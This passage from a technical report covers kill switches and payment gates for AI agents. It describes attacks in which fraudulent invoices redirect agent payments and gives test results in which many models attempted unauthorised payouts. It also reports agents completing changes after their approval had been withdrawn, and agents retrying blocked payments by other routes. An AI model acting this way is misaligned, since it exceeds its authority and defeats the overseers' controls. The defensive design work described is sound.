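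Pushed updates are faster, but silence on the connection can mean either that nothing has changed or that the connection has failed. If one of the four gates loses its connection just before 14:00, it keeps sending $30,000 a minute until somebody notices. The 60-second age limit caps the loss at about $30,000. However, the gate must receive confirmations more often than every 60 seconds, because if it polled only that often, one late refresh would stop legitimate payments.

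For the company in the example, reading the switch from a database for every proposal is probably the better choice. Flag libraries cache values because a busy website may need them thousands of times a second, but this gate needs them only once a second, which an ordinary database can easily handle. The gate should read the main database, since the copies that many companies keep for faster reading can lag behind it. Payments will stop whenever the database is down, however, and the clerks will have to take over.

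A company may also want "off" to take effect faster than "on". Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for other companies' websites, had two outages in late 2025 after configuration changes spread through its network within seconds. In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare promised to release all such changes in stages and watch for errors at each one. That is a sensible way to turn payments on, but if a company also turned them off in stages, the last gate in the sequence would keep letting payments through while engineers checked the first.

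### Layered switches

The pseudocode checks three switches, one for the agent as a whole, one for the type of action and one for the supplier or customer. All three must be on:

```
permitted = agent_on AND action_on AND party_on
```

Suppose a company trusts its agent to pay one electricity supplier and nobody else. It turns on the settings for the agent, payments and that supplier. The gate refuses invoices from all other suppliers because they have no entry, so suppliers added later are off by default. If something goes wrong with payments in general, an operator can turn off `PAYMENTS_ENABLED` and leave the other settings alone.

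When switches are combined with AND, a narrower switch can only take permission away. In many configuration systems, the most specific setting takes precedence instead, so that a team can make exceptions. Under that scheme, the electricity supplier's "on" would override a company-wide "off", and the agent would keep paying that supplier during an emergency.

The layers of a switch can also be stored in different places. Romitelli keeps one value in the code and another in the configuration, and adds a start-up check that stops the program if the configuration enables a behaviour that the code does not allow. A payment gate could use the same check to alert engineers to a conflicting setting before the agent proposes anything.

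A company that wants to begin with 5% of its suppliers should choose them once and keep the list fixed. Romitelli's code does something similar for users, calculating a number from each user's identity so that the same person always falls in the same group. If the gate instead selected 5% of proposals at random, an agent that kept resubmitting a refused invoice would have a better than even chance of getting it through within 14 attempts.

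Each extra layer is another thing that can fail. If the three switches sat in separate systems, each available 99.9% of the time and failing independently, the gate could read all three only 99.7% of the time, and downtime would rise from about 9 hours a year to 26. Reading all the layers from one store in a single request avoids this added downtime and keeps the gate from combining an old value of one switch with a new value of another.

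### Permissions that expire

An expiry time returns the switch to "off" if nobody acts. For example, the treasurer can turn payments on until 17:00, and from then the gate refuses them unless she has renewed the permission. The expiry time also turns off a switch that somebody enabled for a test and forgot.

The age check protects against the gate losing its connection to the master copy, and expiry protects against people no longer monitoring the switch. If the connection breaks at 16:00, the age check stops payments at about 16:01. Without the age check, the gate would keep using its cached copy until expiry stopped payments at 17:00, and without expiry as well, the agent could keep paying all night.

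The drawback is that legitimate payments stop if someone forgets to renew the permission. A warning an hour before the deadline helps, as does setting the deadline for a time when clerks are still at their desks. A scheduled job that renews the permission every day would prevent the interruption, but it would also keep payments on after everyone had forgotten about them.

Expiry relies on an accurate clock. If the gate's clock runs an hour slow, a permission that should end at 17:00 lasts until 18:00. But a confirmation from the master copy would then be timestamped later than the gate's current time, giving the gate's copy a negative age, and under the pseudocode the gate refuses any copy with a negative age.

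### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

A blank value in a settings database caused a worldwide failure at Google Cloud in June 2025. Google's full incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the failure to Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within the customer's quota.

On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. It released the code region by region, but the check never ran during the release because no policy yet called for it. The check had a "red button" to turn it off in an emergency, but the code had no feature flag and did not handle errors properly. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control tried to use the blank fields and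 crashed, then restarted and crashed again.

Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The red button was ready after about 25 minutes and had reached every region within 40. In the us-central1 region, recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting copies of Service Control all accessed the same database at once and overloaded it. Google's preliminary report (2025) put the whole incident at three hours. Ventrata had trouble with its web checkout and payment processing.

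The red button worked, but in 40 minutes the agent in the example, at 60 payments a minute, would have sent 2,400. A flag would have let Google enable the new check gradually, starting with its own internal projects. According to the report, this would have exposed the fault in staging, before it affected customers.

Google announced two remedies that both keep the existing service running when something new goes wrong, although they seem to conflict. It would put every change to critical programs behind a flag that is disabled by default, and make Service Control fail open so that a broken check no longer blocks requests.

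Failing open makes sense for a quota check. If the check breaks and Google serves the request anyway, some customers may use more than their allowance for a few hours, whereas refusing every request shuts down businesses around the world. The harm from a wrongful action is small and the harm from delay is enormous, so the earlier condition for failing closed is not met. For a supplier's invoice, a wrongful payment usually does more harm than a delay. The case for failing open is weaker for Service Control's other task, authorisation, because a broken check could give an unauthorised user access. Google does not say in its report whether that check will also fail open.

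When a payment gate fails closed, clerks can still make the payments, but only if the company still has clerks who can do the work. If an agent has made all of a company's payments for two years, blocking them may be as disruptive as Google's outage.

Cloudflare's second outage began on 5 December 2025, when its engineers used a kill switch on a rule to turn off an internal testing tool (Cloudflare, 2025). They had used the kill-switch system many times, but never on a rule of that type. The system skipped the rule correctly, but a later line of code looked for the rule's result, found nothing and failed. For about 25 minutes, the fault affected customers who accounted for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. In the strict gate, a similar error while turning payments off would do less damage, because the gate refuses payments both when the switch is off and when an error occurs.

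Cloudflare also decided to fail open. When a configuration file is corrupt, its systems will log the error and either return to a "known-good state" or let traffic pass, and some services will probably let customers choose between open and closed. A company should not copy that rule unchanged into its payment gate, because the last known-good state of a payment switch may be "on". It can still use the rule elsewhere in the workflow. For example, if the hourly limit on how many invoices the agent reads stops working, the agent can safely keep reading and drafting, so clerks have something to work from while the gate blocks payments.

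## Where the check sits between the model and the money

The switch can stop a payment only if the payment has to pass the gate that reads it. The gate has to come after the model's last decision about the payment and before any software uses the payment credential, which is the secret key or token the bank requires with each instruction.

If the gate runs too early, the model can still change the payment after it is approved. Suppose the gate approves a draft payment of €4,200 to a known supplier and returns it to the agent to send. The agent then reads an email with a new account number for that supplier and puts that number into the instruction, so the bank receives a different payment from the one the gate checked. To prevent this, the gate should build the bank instruction itself from the values it has checked. It should also run before the instruction is sent, because after that only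 the bank can stop the payment.

The model cannot change a hard switch. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) extends that rule to everything the gate compares a payment with, including spending limits and lists of approved accounts. None of it may come from a model's output, even indirectly or long before the payment.

A company can easily break that rule by accident, for example by letting its agent also update supplier records. A fraudster can then send an invoice with "new bank details". The agent copies them into the supplier's record, and the gate later compares the payment with that record and finds a match. A person has to confirm changes to bank details before the gate relies on them.

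Mellafe Zuvic also wants the gate's policy to stay fixed throughout a conversation with the agent. For a payment switch, that would stop an operator from turning payments off halfway through a run. The company can fix the approved accounts and limits and still let an operator withdraw permission at any time, because the danger is that a model could loosen the rules.

### Hiding the tool, checking the call and withholding the credential

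A company can block an agent's payments in three places, and each leaves a different gap.

| Control | Effect while payments are off | Gap if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the payment tool | The model doesn't see a way to pay | The model may name the tool anyway or reach the bank with another one |
| Check each call | The gate refuses the payment | Other software may call the bank directly |
| Withhold the credential | The agent's software can't identify itself to the bank | Wrong payees and amounts get through once payments are on |

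*KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026), a system for running agents, combines the first two controls. It shows the model only the tools it may use, and ordinary code rejects any other tool name that results from a model error or an attack. A further check limits how much harm a permitted tool may do. For example, an agent may run diagnostic commands but not destructive ones. The experiments mainly measured speed, so they provide little evidence of how well the checks withstand an attacker.

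Hiding the payment tool altogether suits an agent that doesn't handle payments. The company in the example wants its agent to keep drafting while payments are off, so it should give the model a tool that only creates a draft, with the gate controlling what happens to the draft afterward.

Checking each call means checking its payee, account number, amount and currency. A rule that the agent "may use the payment tool" allows both a €4,200 payment to the electricity supplier and a €420,000 payment to a stranger.

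The credential should stay outside the agent's reach even when payments are on. If it is stored on the same machine as an agent that can run code, the agent could send its own request to the bank and skip the gate. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026) describes payment providers that let an agent start a payment with a user's preapproved card or other method without seeing the underlying credentials. The company can do the same with a small payment service that holds the credential and uses it only for payments the gate has permitted. If the service instead gives the agent a token that lasts an hour, payments can continue for up to an hour after someone turns payments off.

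### What agent frameworks check by default

Many companies build agents on a framework, a library that passes the model's requests to tools. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three frameworks, looking for ordinary code that checks the values in each request before the tool runs and refuses the request if the check fails. The three were LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

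None of the three had such a check by default. LangChain and LangGraph find the tool by name, generally check that the request has the right form, and run it. A person approves the call only if a developer has added that step. LlamaIndex works much the same way. If the model requests a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports the error to the model and doesn't treat the request as a security event.

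Stripe's toolkit has more protection because a developer can list the permitted actions and restrict what the company's Stripe key can do. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and other details as the model supplied them. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's own servers, which may run further checks, and does not claim that any of the three frameworks has a security flaw. The frameworks leave the decision to the developer, who may not realise this.

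An agent built this way can become what a 1988 paper by N. Hardy called a confused deputy, a program that outsiders trick into misusing powers it legitimately holds. Checking the format of an account number won't prevent this, because a thief's account number can also have the right number of digits. The remedy is complete mediation, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, which requires a system to check every use of a power.

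### ScopeGate and its tests

Mellafe Zuvic's own gate, ScopeGate, puts each request through five stages, and no language model takes part.

1. Scope: the operator's policy must list the tool.
2. Authorisation: restricted values, such as the destination account, must be on an approved list.
3. Money ceiling: the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and the limit.
4. Idempotency: where the policy requires it, the request must carry a trusted idempotency key, which helps to prevent repeated payments.
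5. Default deny: ScopeGate refuses anything that has not passed every stage, including requests that cause an error.

A default-off switch would fit in front of these stages. With payments off, the gate has no need to examine the payee.

Mellafe Zuvic summarises a companion test of how often 27 models under attack made requests that such a gate has to stop. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind a company might choose for large volumes of work, attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average. The average for 15 flagship models was 18.9%. Individual rates ranged from 100% for GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and some flagships had high rates. The comparison of averages has no confidence interval, and the sorting into cheap and flagship models is Mellafe Zuvic's own.

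These rates measure attempts in a sandbox, where no money could move. They are far higher than Uchibeke's rate of one forbidden payment in about 550 runs, but the two tests used different attacks, and Uchibeke counted completed transfers. Both results support checking the request itself, because switching to a cheaper model may also change how often a company's agent makes a wrong request.

In tests of ScopeGate with a simulated merchant, a request to redirect the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account went through on LangChain's normal path. ScopeGate refused the same request because the account was not on the approved list.

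| Test of ScopeGate | Unauthorised requests | Allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prepared attempts to get around the gate | 48 | 0 |
| Attempts by a model that saw the reasons for each refusal | 29 | 0 |
| Payouts requested by Latam-GPT, a model based on Llama | 10 | 0 |

The model that saw the refusals had 40 tries, of which nine were malformed and two were harmless requests that ScopeGate correctly allowed. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air also each requested an unauthorised payout in all ten of its trials, and ScopeGate refused every one.

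The prepared attempts exposed a real error in an earlier prototype. Programming languages have a special value called NaN, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than something comes out false. The two lines below look equivalent, but only the second stops it:

```
if amount > ceiling: refuse
if not (0 <= amount <= ceiling): refuse
```

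NaN is not greater than the ceiling, so the first line lets the payment continue. It is also not within the permitted range, so the second line refuses it. The prototype used the first kind of comparison. A real bank would probably reject an amount of NaN, but the same mistake could let through other values the programmer did not foresee. The current version defines which amounts are acceptable and refuses the rest.

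The results come from a preprint by a single author, Mellafe Zuvic, who used mocked payments and wrote or set up most of the attacks. Mellafe Zuvic says the results do not prove that the gate is impossible to bypass. The test for needless refusals was especially small. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate requests in the main test, but a gate that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate payments would still allow ten in a row about one time in 18.

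ScopeGate also can't check whether the company owes the money. If the agent pays an approved supplier €4,200 for goods that never arrived, the payment passes every stage. ScopeGate's ceiling applies only to single payments, so the company still needs its cap on the total.

### Every route to the bank

The company's check covers only the payment routes that pass through it. Engineers usually include the obvious route, from the agent's payment tool to the bank, but may overlook others.

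- Retries. When the bank's reply is late, a background program may send the instruction again. It must go through the gate each time, because someone may have turned payments off since the first attempt.
- Batch jobs. The agent adds payments to a file during the day and a scheduled job sends the file at 18:00. If the gate checked each payment only when the agent added it, turning payments off at 17:00 has no effect on that day's file.
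- Other agents. A payment agent that meets a refusal may pass the task to a treasury agent with its own access to the bank. The gate has to apply to both, and the switch for the original agent should still count after the handover.
- Administrative interfaces. An agent that can use a web browser may be able to pay through the bank's website if a clerk has left a session open. Consoles for databases and payment providers offer similar ways round.

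Guerin and Guerin apply the same checks to a request whether it was in the agent's first plan, in a revised plan or added while the agent was running. This matters because their system responds to a failed step by trying different values or a different tool. Retrying this way is useful when a web search fails, but after a refused payment it could lead the agent to a route that the engineers forgot to cover with the checks.

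The company can't be sure it has listed every route, so it should also keep the bank credential only in a single payment service behind the gate. A forgotten script then can't authenticate to the bank. If the bank offers the option, the company can also have it accept automated instructions only from that service. Clerks need their own logins so they can pay by hand while the agent's payments are off, and the agent must not be able to use those logins.

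Where the gate runs affects how much it can cover. Mellafe Zuvic describes three places: inside the agent's application, in a small program beside it on the same machine, or in a central gateway that all traffic passes through. A gate inside the application is easy to add, but developers must add it to each application separately. A central gateway can cover every application, but its failure would stop all payments. Mellafe Zuvic tested only the gate inside the application and argues that the other two would be equally secure if every call passed through them.

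The company can test its payment routes by turning payments off and trying each route in the bank's test system. It can also compare the bank statement with the gate's log every day. A payment made with the agent's credential but missing from the log bypassed the gate.

### When approval and payment are minutes apart

Even a gate in the right place can check too early. Suppose the agent drafts a payment at 13:50, the gate finds that payments are on, and the draft waits for a manager. At 14:00 an operator turns payments off because a supplier file is corrupt. The manager doesn't know this and approves the draft at 14:10. If the gate doesn't check the switch again after the approval, the money goes out.

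Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, studies this gap and proposes commit-time authorization. Under this rule, a system may make a change only if a complete and current justification covers that exact change at the moment it takes effect. The justification has up to five parts, which for a supplier payment could be:

- a live approval that nobody has withdrawn;
- current facts, such as the bank details the manager saw;
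- completed earlier steps, such as confirmation that the goods arrived;
- an exact match between the approved payment and the one about to go out;
- a permitted path, meaning that the agent's run is still valid and, in the company's case, that payments are on.

All the parts must belong to the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a payment using version 7 of a supplier's record. The supplier's account number then changes, which creates version 8, and a second manager approves that version but later withdraws her approval. A gate that checked separately for a live approval and a current record could pass the payment, because the first approval is still live and version 8 is current, even though nobody now approves paying the new account. Santos-Grueiro found this kind of error only in constructed cases.

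Simpler mismatches have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in three AI agent products (Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code). In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, for example because the approval screen had left out part of the command. In the other five, the approval remained in force after something it relied on had changed. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the problem is across agents. An approval screen for payments could similarly show a supplier's name but hide the account number.

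The study also tested whether models would notice on their own that an approval no longer held. Five models worked through 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to records on simulated services. Their instructions allowed changes only while the approval and its conditions held. During the task, someone withdrew the approval or altered a fact it depended on. The table shows how many runs the model completed anyway when the service did not check whether the approval still held.

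| Model | No signal | Notice sent | Status tool available |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter refused some requests. The first column includes many runs in which the model had no way to discover the change. But even when its tools could have revealed the change, each model went ahead in more than half of the cases. A status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but made much less difference to models that seldom used it.

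Notices worked well for three of the models when they arrived in time. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures in that column happened because it requested the change before any notice could reach it. In a separate test with LangChain's approval step, the change came between the model's request and the tool run, so the model could not react. LangChain carried out all 28 requests without rechecking the approval's conditions. In matching runs with Santos-Grueiro's check added, the system refused all 28.

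The check and the change have to happen as one indivisible step. When Santos-Grueiro put the approval and the record in separate services, rereading the conditions shortly before the change caught approvals that someone had already withdrawn, but missed those withdrawn just after the check.

A company can do this in its own database, but the bank won't join the transaction. The nearest equivalent is a short-lived release:

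```
in one transaction, with the switch locked:
    require may_act("PAYMENTS", payment.payee, now)
    require a live approval that matches payment exactly
    mark payment as released for 5 seconds

then, in the payment service:
    if the release is unused and unexpired:
        mark it used and send the payment
    otherwise:
        return the payment to the gate
```

Locking the switch prevents an operator from turning payments off between the check and the release. Her command takes effect just before both steps or just after them. From then on, the gate releases nothing more, and any earlier release expires within five seconds. At 60 payments a minute averaging $2,000, at most about five payments, worth $10,000 in total, could still go to the bank.

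Santos-Grueiro uses a similar single-use reservation between services and accepts the same weakness: a reservation can remain valid until it expires, even after the approval behind it has ended. Shortening the reservation reduces this exposure but can block legitimate work. In one test on a desktop computer with 16 requests at a time, almost none finished within a tenth of a second, but over 98% finished within one second when they concerned different records. The check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took around 50 milliseconds, which is a negligible delay for a payment.

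The study has a single author and used invented tasks, none of which sent money through a bank. Its protected services made no unauthorised changes, but this follows from the design because the services and the scoring applied the same rule. The evidence about unprotected agents is more informative, and it gives the company good reason to check the switch in code at the last moment, whatever it has told the agent.

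### The gate in two wider frameworks

Davidovic and Tourpe propose dividing agent payments into three layers as a design principle. Their work appears in a series published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), but the views are their own and not necessarily the IMF's.

| Layer | What happens there | In the company's example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and orchestration | An AI model turns a goal into a structured proposal | The agent reads the invoice and drafts a payment of €4,200 |
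| Control and authorisation | Fixed rules accept or refuse the proposal | The gate checks the switch, payee, amount and approval |
| Settlement | The payment system carries out the instruction unchanged | The banks move the money |

Payment systems, unlike language models, must produce predictable and legally final results. Davidovic and Tourpe therefore keep the model's reasoning in the first layer. A fraud model may inform the rules in the second layer, but it does not authorise payments. The company's gate and the default-off switch both belong in the second layer.

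In July 2026, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published a more detailed design for this middle layer with banks and technology firms. *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) is a proposal, not regulatory guidance, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). It puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and the resulting action. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI* lists payments and treasury work among SAFR's uses so far and describes four components.

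An identity check confirms which registered agent is making the request. A controls repository holds the institution's rules, drawn from its policies, regulations, product terms and customers' instructions. A disposition engine compares the request with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. An audit log records every decision, and any change to the log leaves a trace.

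`PAYMENTS_ENABLED` would be one of the rules in the repository. While the switch is off, the engine should deny the agent's payment or escalate it to a clerk, who can pay the supplier under her own login. "Auto-execute" would require the switch to be on and the payment to meet every other condition.

The designs differ on what the agent should learn from a refusal. In Davidovic and Tourpe's design, a failed proposal may go back to the agent for revision. Guerin and Guerin give the model only a general error, because an agent under an attacker's influence could use the reasons for a refusal to work out what the gate will accept. In Mellafe Zuvic's test, an attacking model was given those reasons and still got nothing through, though it had only 40 tries. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, four of the models read the current record after a refusal before trying again in all 20 runs. They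 then made 19 authorised changes and no unauthorised ones.

An agent can correct an out-of-date amount if the error message identifies the problem. It can do nothing about a switch that is off, and retrying only gives a clerk more proposals to read. In that case, the gate should return a message that the draft has gone to a person and the agent's part of the task is finished, and record the full reason in the log for the treasurer.

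## Switching payments off, before and during a run

While `PAYMENTS_ENABLED` is false, the gate refuses every payment the agent proposes. The company still owes its suppliers, so it has to decide whether the gate should drop each refused proposal, record it as a dry run or queue it for a person.

| What the gate does | What happens to the invoice | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the proposal | It stays unpaid until someone notices | Late payment, or an agent that keeps proposing it |
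| Records a dry run | A clerk pays it as before, and the gate logs what it would have sent | Other software mistakes the dry run for a payment |
| Queues it for a person | A clerk checks the draft and pays it | The queue grows faster than the clerks can clear it |

Dropping proposals suits a test system, where the invoices aren't real. With live invoices, it leaves the supplier to discover the problem.

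A dry run is most useful before the company turns payments on for the first time. The gate runs all its other checks, then logs the payment instruction instead of sending it. Staff can then compare the log with what the clerks paid. If 1,000 dry runs contain no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, and that assumes errors occur independently, which is optimistic. For an agent sending 60 payments a minute at an average of $2,000, a 0.3% error rate would mean $360 a minute in wrong payments.

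The gate must give a dry run its own status, such as "simulated". If the gate returned "success", the accounting software might mark the invoice as paid.

For live invoices, a queue is usually the best choice, as long as a person empties it. Some designs instead keep the drafts until the switch comes back on and then send them automatically. Switching payments off then only postpones them, and an operator who turns the switch back on may not realise how many are waiting.

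### Off at 14:00, with 600 payments gone

Suppose the company starts a run of 1,000 supplier payments, averaging $2,000 each, at 13:50 and sends one every second. At 14:00 an operator learns that the supplier file contains some wrong account numbers, and she turns payments off. By then the company has sent 600 payments.

| State at 14:00 | Payments | What "off" prevents | What the company can still try |
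|---|---:|---|---|
| Unsent | 400 | The payment | Nothing more is necessary |
| Submitted, no reply yet | 40 | A second attempt | Ask the bank what happened, and ask it to cancel |
| Accepted for tonight's batch | 260 | Nothing | Ask the bank to pull the payment, or seek a reversal later |
| Final | 300 | Nothing | Ask the payee's bank to return the money |

The switch keeps nearly all of the unsent $800,000 in the company's account. Up to five of the 400 payments may still go out in the next few seconds, because the gate has already released them. The switch has no effect on the $1.2 million already sent.

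The operator should next call the bank about the 260 payments in tonight's batch. The bank may be able to pull them if it hasn't yet passed them on, depending on its contract with the company and the time of day. These are the only payments for which a few minutes' delay by the company could still make a large difference.

### Asking for the money back

Of the 300 final payments, 290 went through FedNow and ten through Fedwire, both of which the US Federal Reserve runs. FedNow handles instant payments at all hours. Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026), a payment is final when the service records the debit and the credit in the accounts the two banks settle through. The payee's bank should then make the money available within seconds.

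After that, the company's bank can only send a return request, normally within 60 days. This limit does not apply to reports of fraud. The payee's bank may agree, refuse, return part of the money or reply that it is investigating. It should answer by midnight on the next business day and finish any investigation within ten business days.

Some FedNow payments can still be sent back after the banks have settled, before the payee can spend the money. The payee's bank can accept a payment "without posting" while it investigates, and must return the money if it then rejects the payment. A quick warning from the company's bank could therefore help the company recover the money.

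Fedwire is the wire service for large and urgent payments. The Federal Reserve Board describes Fedwire transfers as "immediate, final, and irrevocable once processed". Under Regulation J (published online in the eCFR, the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations), a Reserve Bank has paid the receiving bank once it credits that bank's account or sends it the payment order, whichever comes first. According to the Federal Reserve Banks' *Format Frequently Asked Questions*, the company's bank can ask for a settled wire back, but the receiving bank can refuse.

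Regulation J also lets a Reserve Bank rely on the number that identifies the payee's bank, even if the order names a different bank, unless the Reserve Bank knows about the mismatch. A payment with the right bank name but the wrong number may therefore still go through, so the company's gate has to check the number.

Instant payments in euros follow similar rules. They must finish within ten seconds, and since October 2025 the SEPA Instant scheme has allowed only one recall per payment, according to the European Central Bank. The European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025) distinguishes a "recall", which the payer's bank sends for one of the reasons listed in the scheme's rules, from a "request for recall by the originator", which it sends when the payer wants the money back for some other reason. The payee's bank can refuse either. If it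 agrees, it may charge a fee, which can include any loss from converting the money into another currency and back.

The 260 payments in tonight's batch will go through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the US network for wages, bills and other routine transfers. ACH payments are easier to reverse than wires, but only for certain errors. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, lists them in *Reversals and Enforcement* as duplicates, wrong payees, wrong amounts, some wrong dates and certain final wage payments. The reversal must reach the payee's bank within five banking days of settlement. According to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), that bank has no duty to process the reversal and may return it if the payee's account no longer holds enough money.

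Suppose the corrupt file changed only five of the 260 account numbers, and the company panics and tries to reverse the whole batch. The other 255 payments, worth about $510,000, contain no listed error, so reversing them would break the rules. Turning the switch off does not count as an error in the payment, and neither does failing to fund it. Nacha can treat a wilful or reckless breach as egregious if it involves several payments totalling at least $500,000. The penalties can include a fine of up to $500,000 and an order to the bank to suspend the company from sending ACH payments.

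If the company has grounds to reverse a whole file, it must also send a corrected file, unless the original was a duplicate. The corrected file contains payments, so a clerk has to prepare and send it while the agent's payments are off.

For problems outside the list, the company's bank can ask the payee's bank to return an ACH payment for any reason. The payee's bank may decline, but it must report its decision or the request's status within ten banking days, according to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* (2024). This requirement took effect on 1 April 2025, according to Nacha's *ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2024* (2024).

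### Who bears the loss

If the payee's bank refuses, the company may want its own bank to cover the loss. US law gives the company little help with this, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis of payments by AI agents from the law firm Goodwin.

Commercial payments and wires come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which all 50 states have adopted in nearly the same form. Under it, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a secret key that signs each instruction. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer, even if the customer never authorised it. In the example, the company's own payment service sent all 600 instructions with a valid credential, so the bank could probably show that it had followed the procedure in good faith.

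Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. If a consumer gives an agent her login details, the law presumes that she authorised its payments, even those beyond what she intended, until she notifies her bank that she has withdrawn the agent's authority. Credit cards offer somewhat more protection, since a cardholder can dispute charges for goods that never arrived or that she did not accept, whoever placed the order.

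Turning off a company's internal switch, `PAYMENTS_ENABLED`, does not notify its bank, so someone who has stolen the agent's credential can still use it elsewhere. If the company suspects theft, it must also ask the bank to cancel the credential.

Goodwin finds the law less clear on disputes between a user and the business that provides the agent. The outcome depends on what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The article cites no court ruling on a payment by an AI agent, and the statutes it discusses do not mention such agents. The company should not count on anyone else to cover its loss. The gate stops a payment before the money leaves, whereas a recall recovers only what another bank agrees to return.

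### When the bank does not reply

For 40 of the 600 payments, the company has sent an instruction and heard nothing. The bank may have made the payment, refused it or never received the instruction. If the company sends the instruction again, it may pay twice, and if it assumes the payment succeeded, the supplier may get nothing.

Banks face the same problem when they send payments to the Federal Reserve. On FedNow, a bank that gets no answer should wait until at least 25 seconds after the message's timestamp, then ask for the message's status. If the service replies that it can't find the message, the bank can resend it with the same message number. If the service has rejected the payment, the bank must use a new number to try again.

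On Fedwire, a bank that resends a payment message marks it as a possible duplicate. The service rejects the message if it has already processed one with the same accountability number. Fedwire payments also carry a second reference meant to identify the payment from end to end, but according to the Federal Reserve Banks, the service checks only its format and would accept the same one twice. A bank that retried with a new accountability number could therefore pay twice.

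An idempotency key is a unique label on a payment instruction that lets the company's bank recognise a repeat and not pay again. The gate should create one key for each approved payment and use it for every attempt at that payment.

The order in which the company writes its records also matters. Das (2026), in *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement*, recommends recording a payment as pending before sending it. Applied to the company's payment service, the sequence is:

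```
record invoice, key and "PENDING"
send the payment with that key
when the bank confirms, change "PENDING" to "SENT"

after a crash:
    for each "PENDING" record, ask the bank about its key
```

If the service crashes after the bank has paid but before it records "SENT", the invoice still has a pending record. The restarted service checks the payment's status with the bank and does not pay again. If the service wrote its first record only after the bank replied, then after the same crash the service would have no record of the payment and would probably repeat it when restarted.

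An idempotency key doesn't prevent duplicate payments if the sender can choose a new key. An agent that sees "no reply" may treat the invoice as unpaid and propose the payment again, and if it uses a new key, the bank would treat the second payment as new. Das proposes making each permission valid for one exact payment and a single use, like the gate's five-second release. The proposal is one author's draft, not an adopted standard, but a company can apply the idea in its own database by allowing only one open payment per invoice.

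When payments are off, the gate blocks all retries, but the payment service can still check the status of the 40 with the bank because a status check doesn't move money.

### Turning payments back on

By 10:00 the next morning, the company has corrected the supplier file. If the operator simply turned the switch on, three things could go wrong.

The 400 unsent payments might go out as fast as the software could send them. If the correction had missed something, most of the damage would be done before anyone noticed. The treasurer may also have moved the money elsewhere overnight, expecting the run to stay stopped.

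Some of the instructions are out of date. They still contain yesterday's account numbers, and a supplier may have cancelled an invoice since then. Das makes permissions expire quickly so that an instruction can't wait in a queue overnight and go out after the list of risky payees has changed. In the example in Das's draft, permission for a payment lasts ten seconds.

Suppose the clerks also paid 90 urgent invoices by hand through the bank's website. Those payments did not carry the gate's idempotency keys, so the bank would accept the agent's payments for the same invoices as new.

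A safer restart goes in this order:

1. Keep payments off until someone has found the cause, corrected the data and checked the correction.
2. Ask the bank about each of the 40 unanswered payments, and leave any that remain unknown out of the restart.
3. Compare the run with the bank's records, including batch payments that have not settled yet, and with the clerks' own list. Close every invoice that someone has already paid.
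4. Delete the old drafts and approvals. Let the agent draft the remaining 310 again from current records, and put them through approval.
5. Set a cap of $20,000, turn payments on and send about ten.
6. Check those ten at the bank, then raise the cap in steps, starting with the invoices that are most overdue.

A payment with an unknown outcome keeps its old key so a later attempt can't create a duplicate. Waiting overnight may resolve some of these cases. Fedwire, for example, reports whether each pending payment has settled or failed by the close of business.

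### When stopping causes the harm

The restart takes most of a morning, on top of the time the payments were off. Meanwhile, employees may go without wages, suppliers may charge late fees or stop deliveries, and a broker may sell the company's investments because collateral hasn't arrived. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, argues that taking an AI system offline in the middle of payments without a fallback "is its own operational incident".

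The objection is strongest when the company has too few people to take over. Suppose three clerks divide the 400 unsent payments among themselves, and each payment takes one clerk three minutes. That is 20 hours of work in total, so if they start at 14:00 they finish at 20:40. Fedwire stops accepting payments for banks' customers at 18:45 Eastern time, and the company's bank may set an earlier deadline. FedNow stays open, but it can't reach a payee whose bank doesn't use it.

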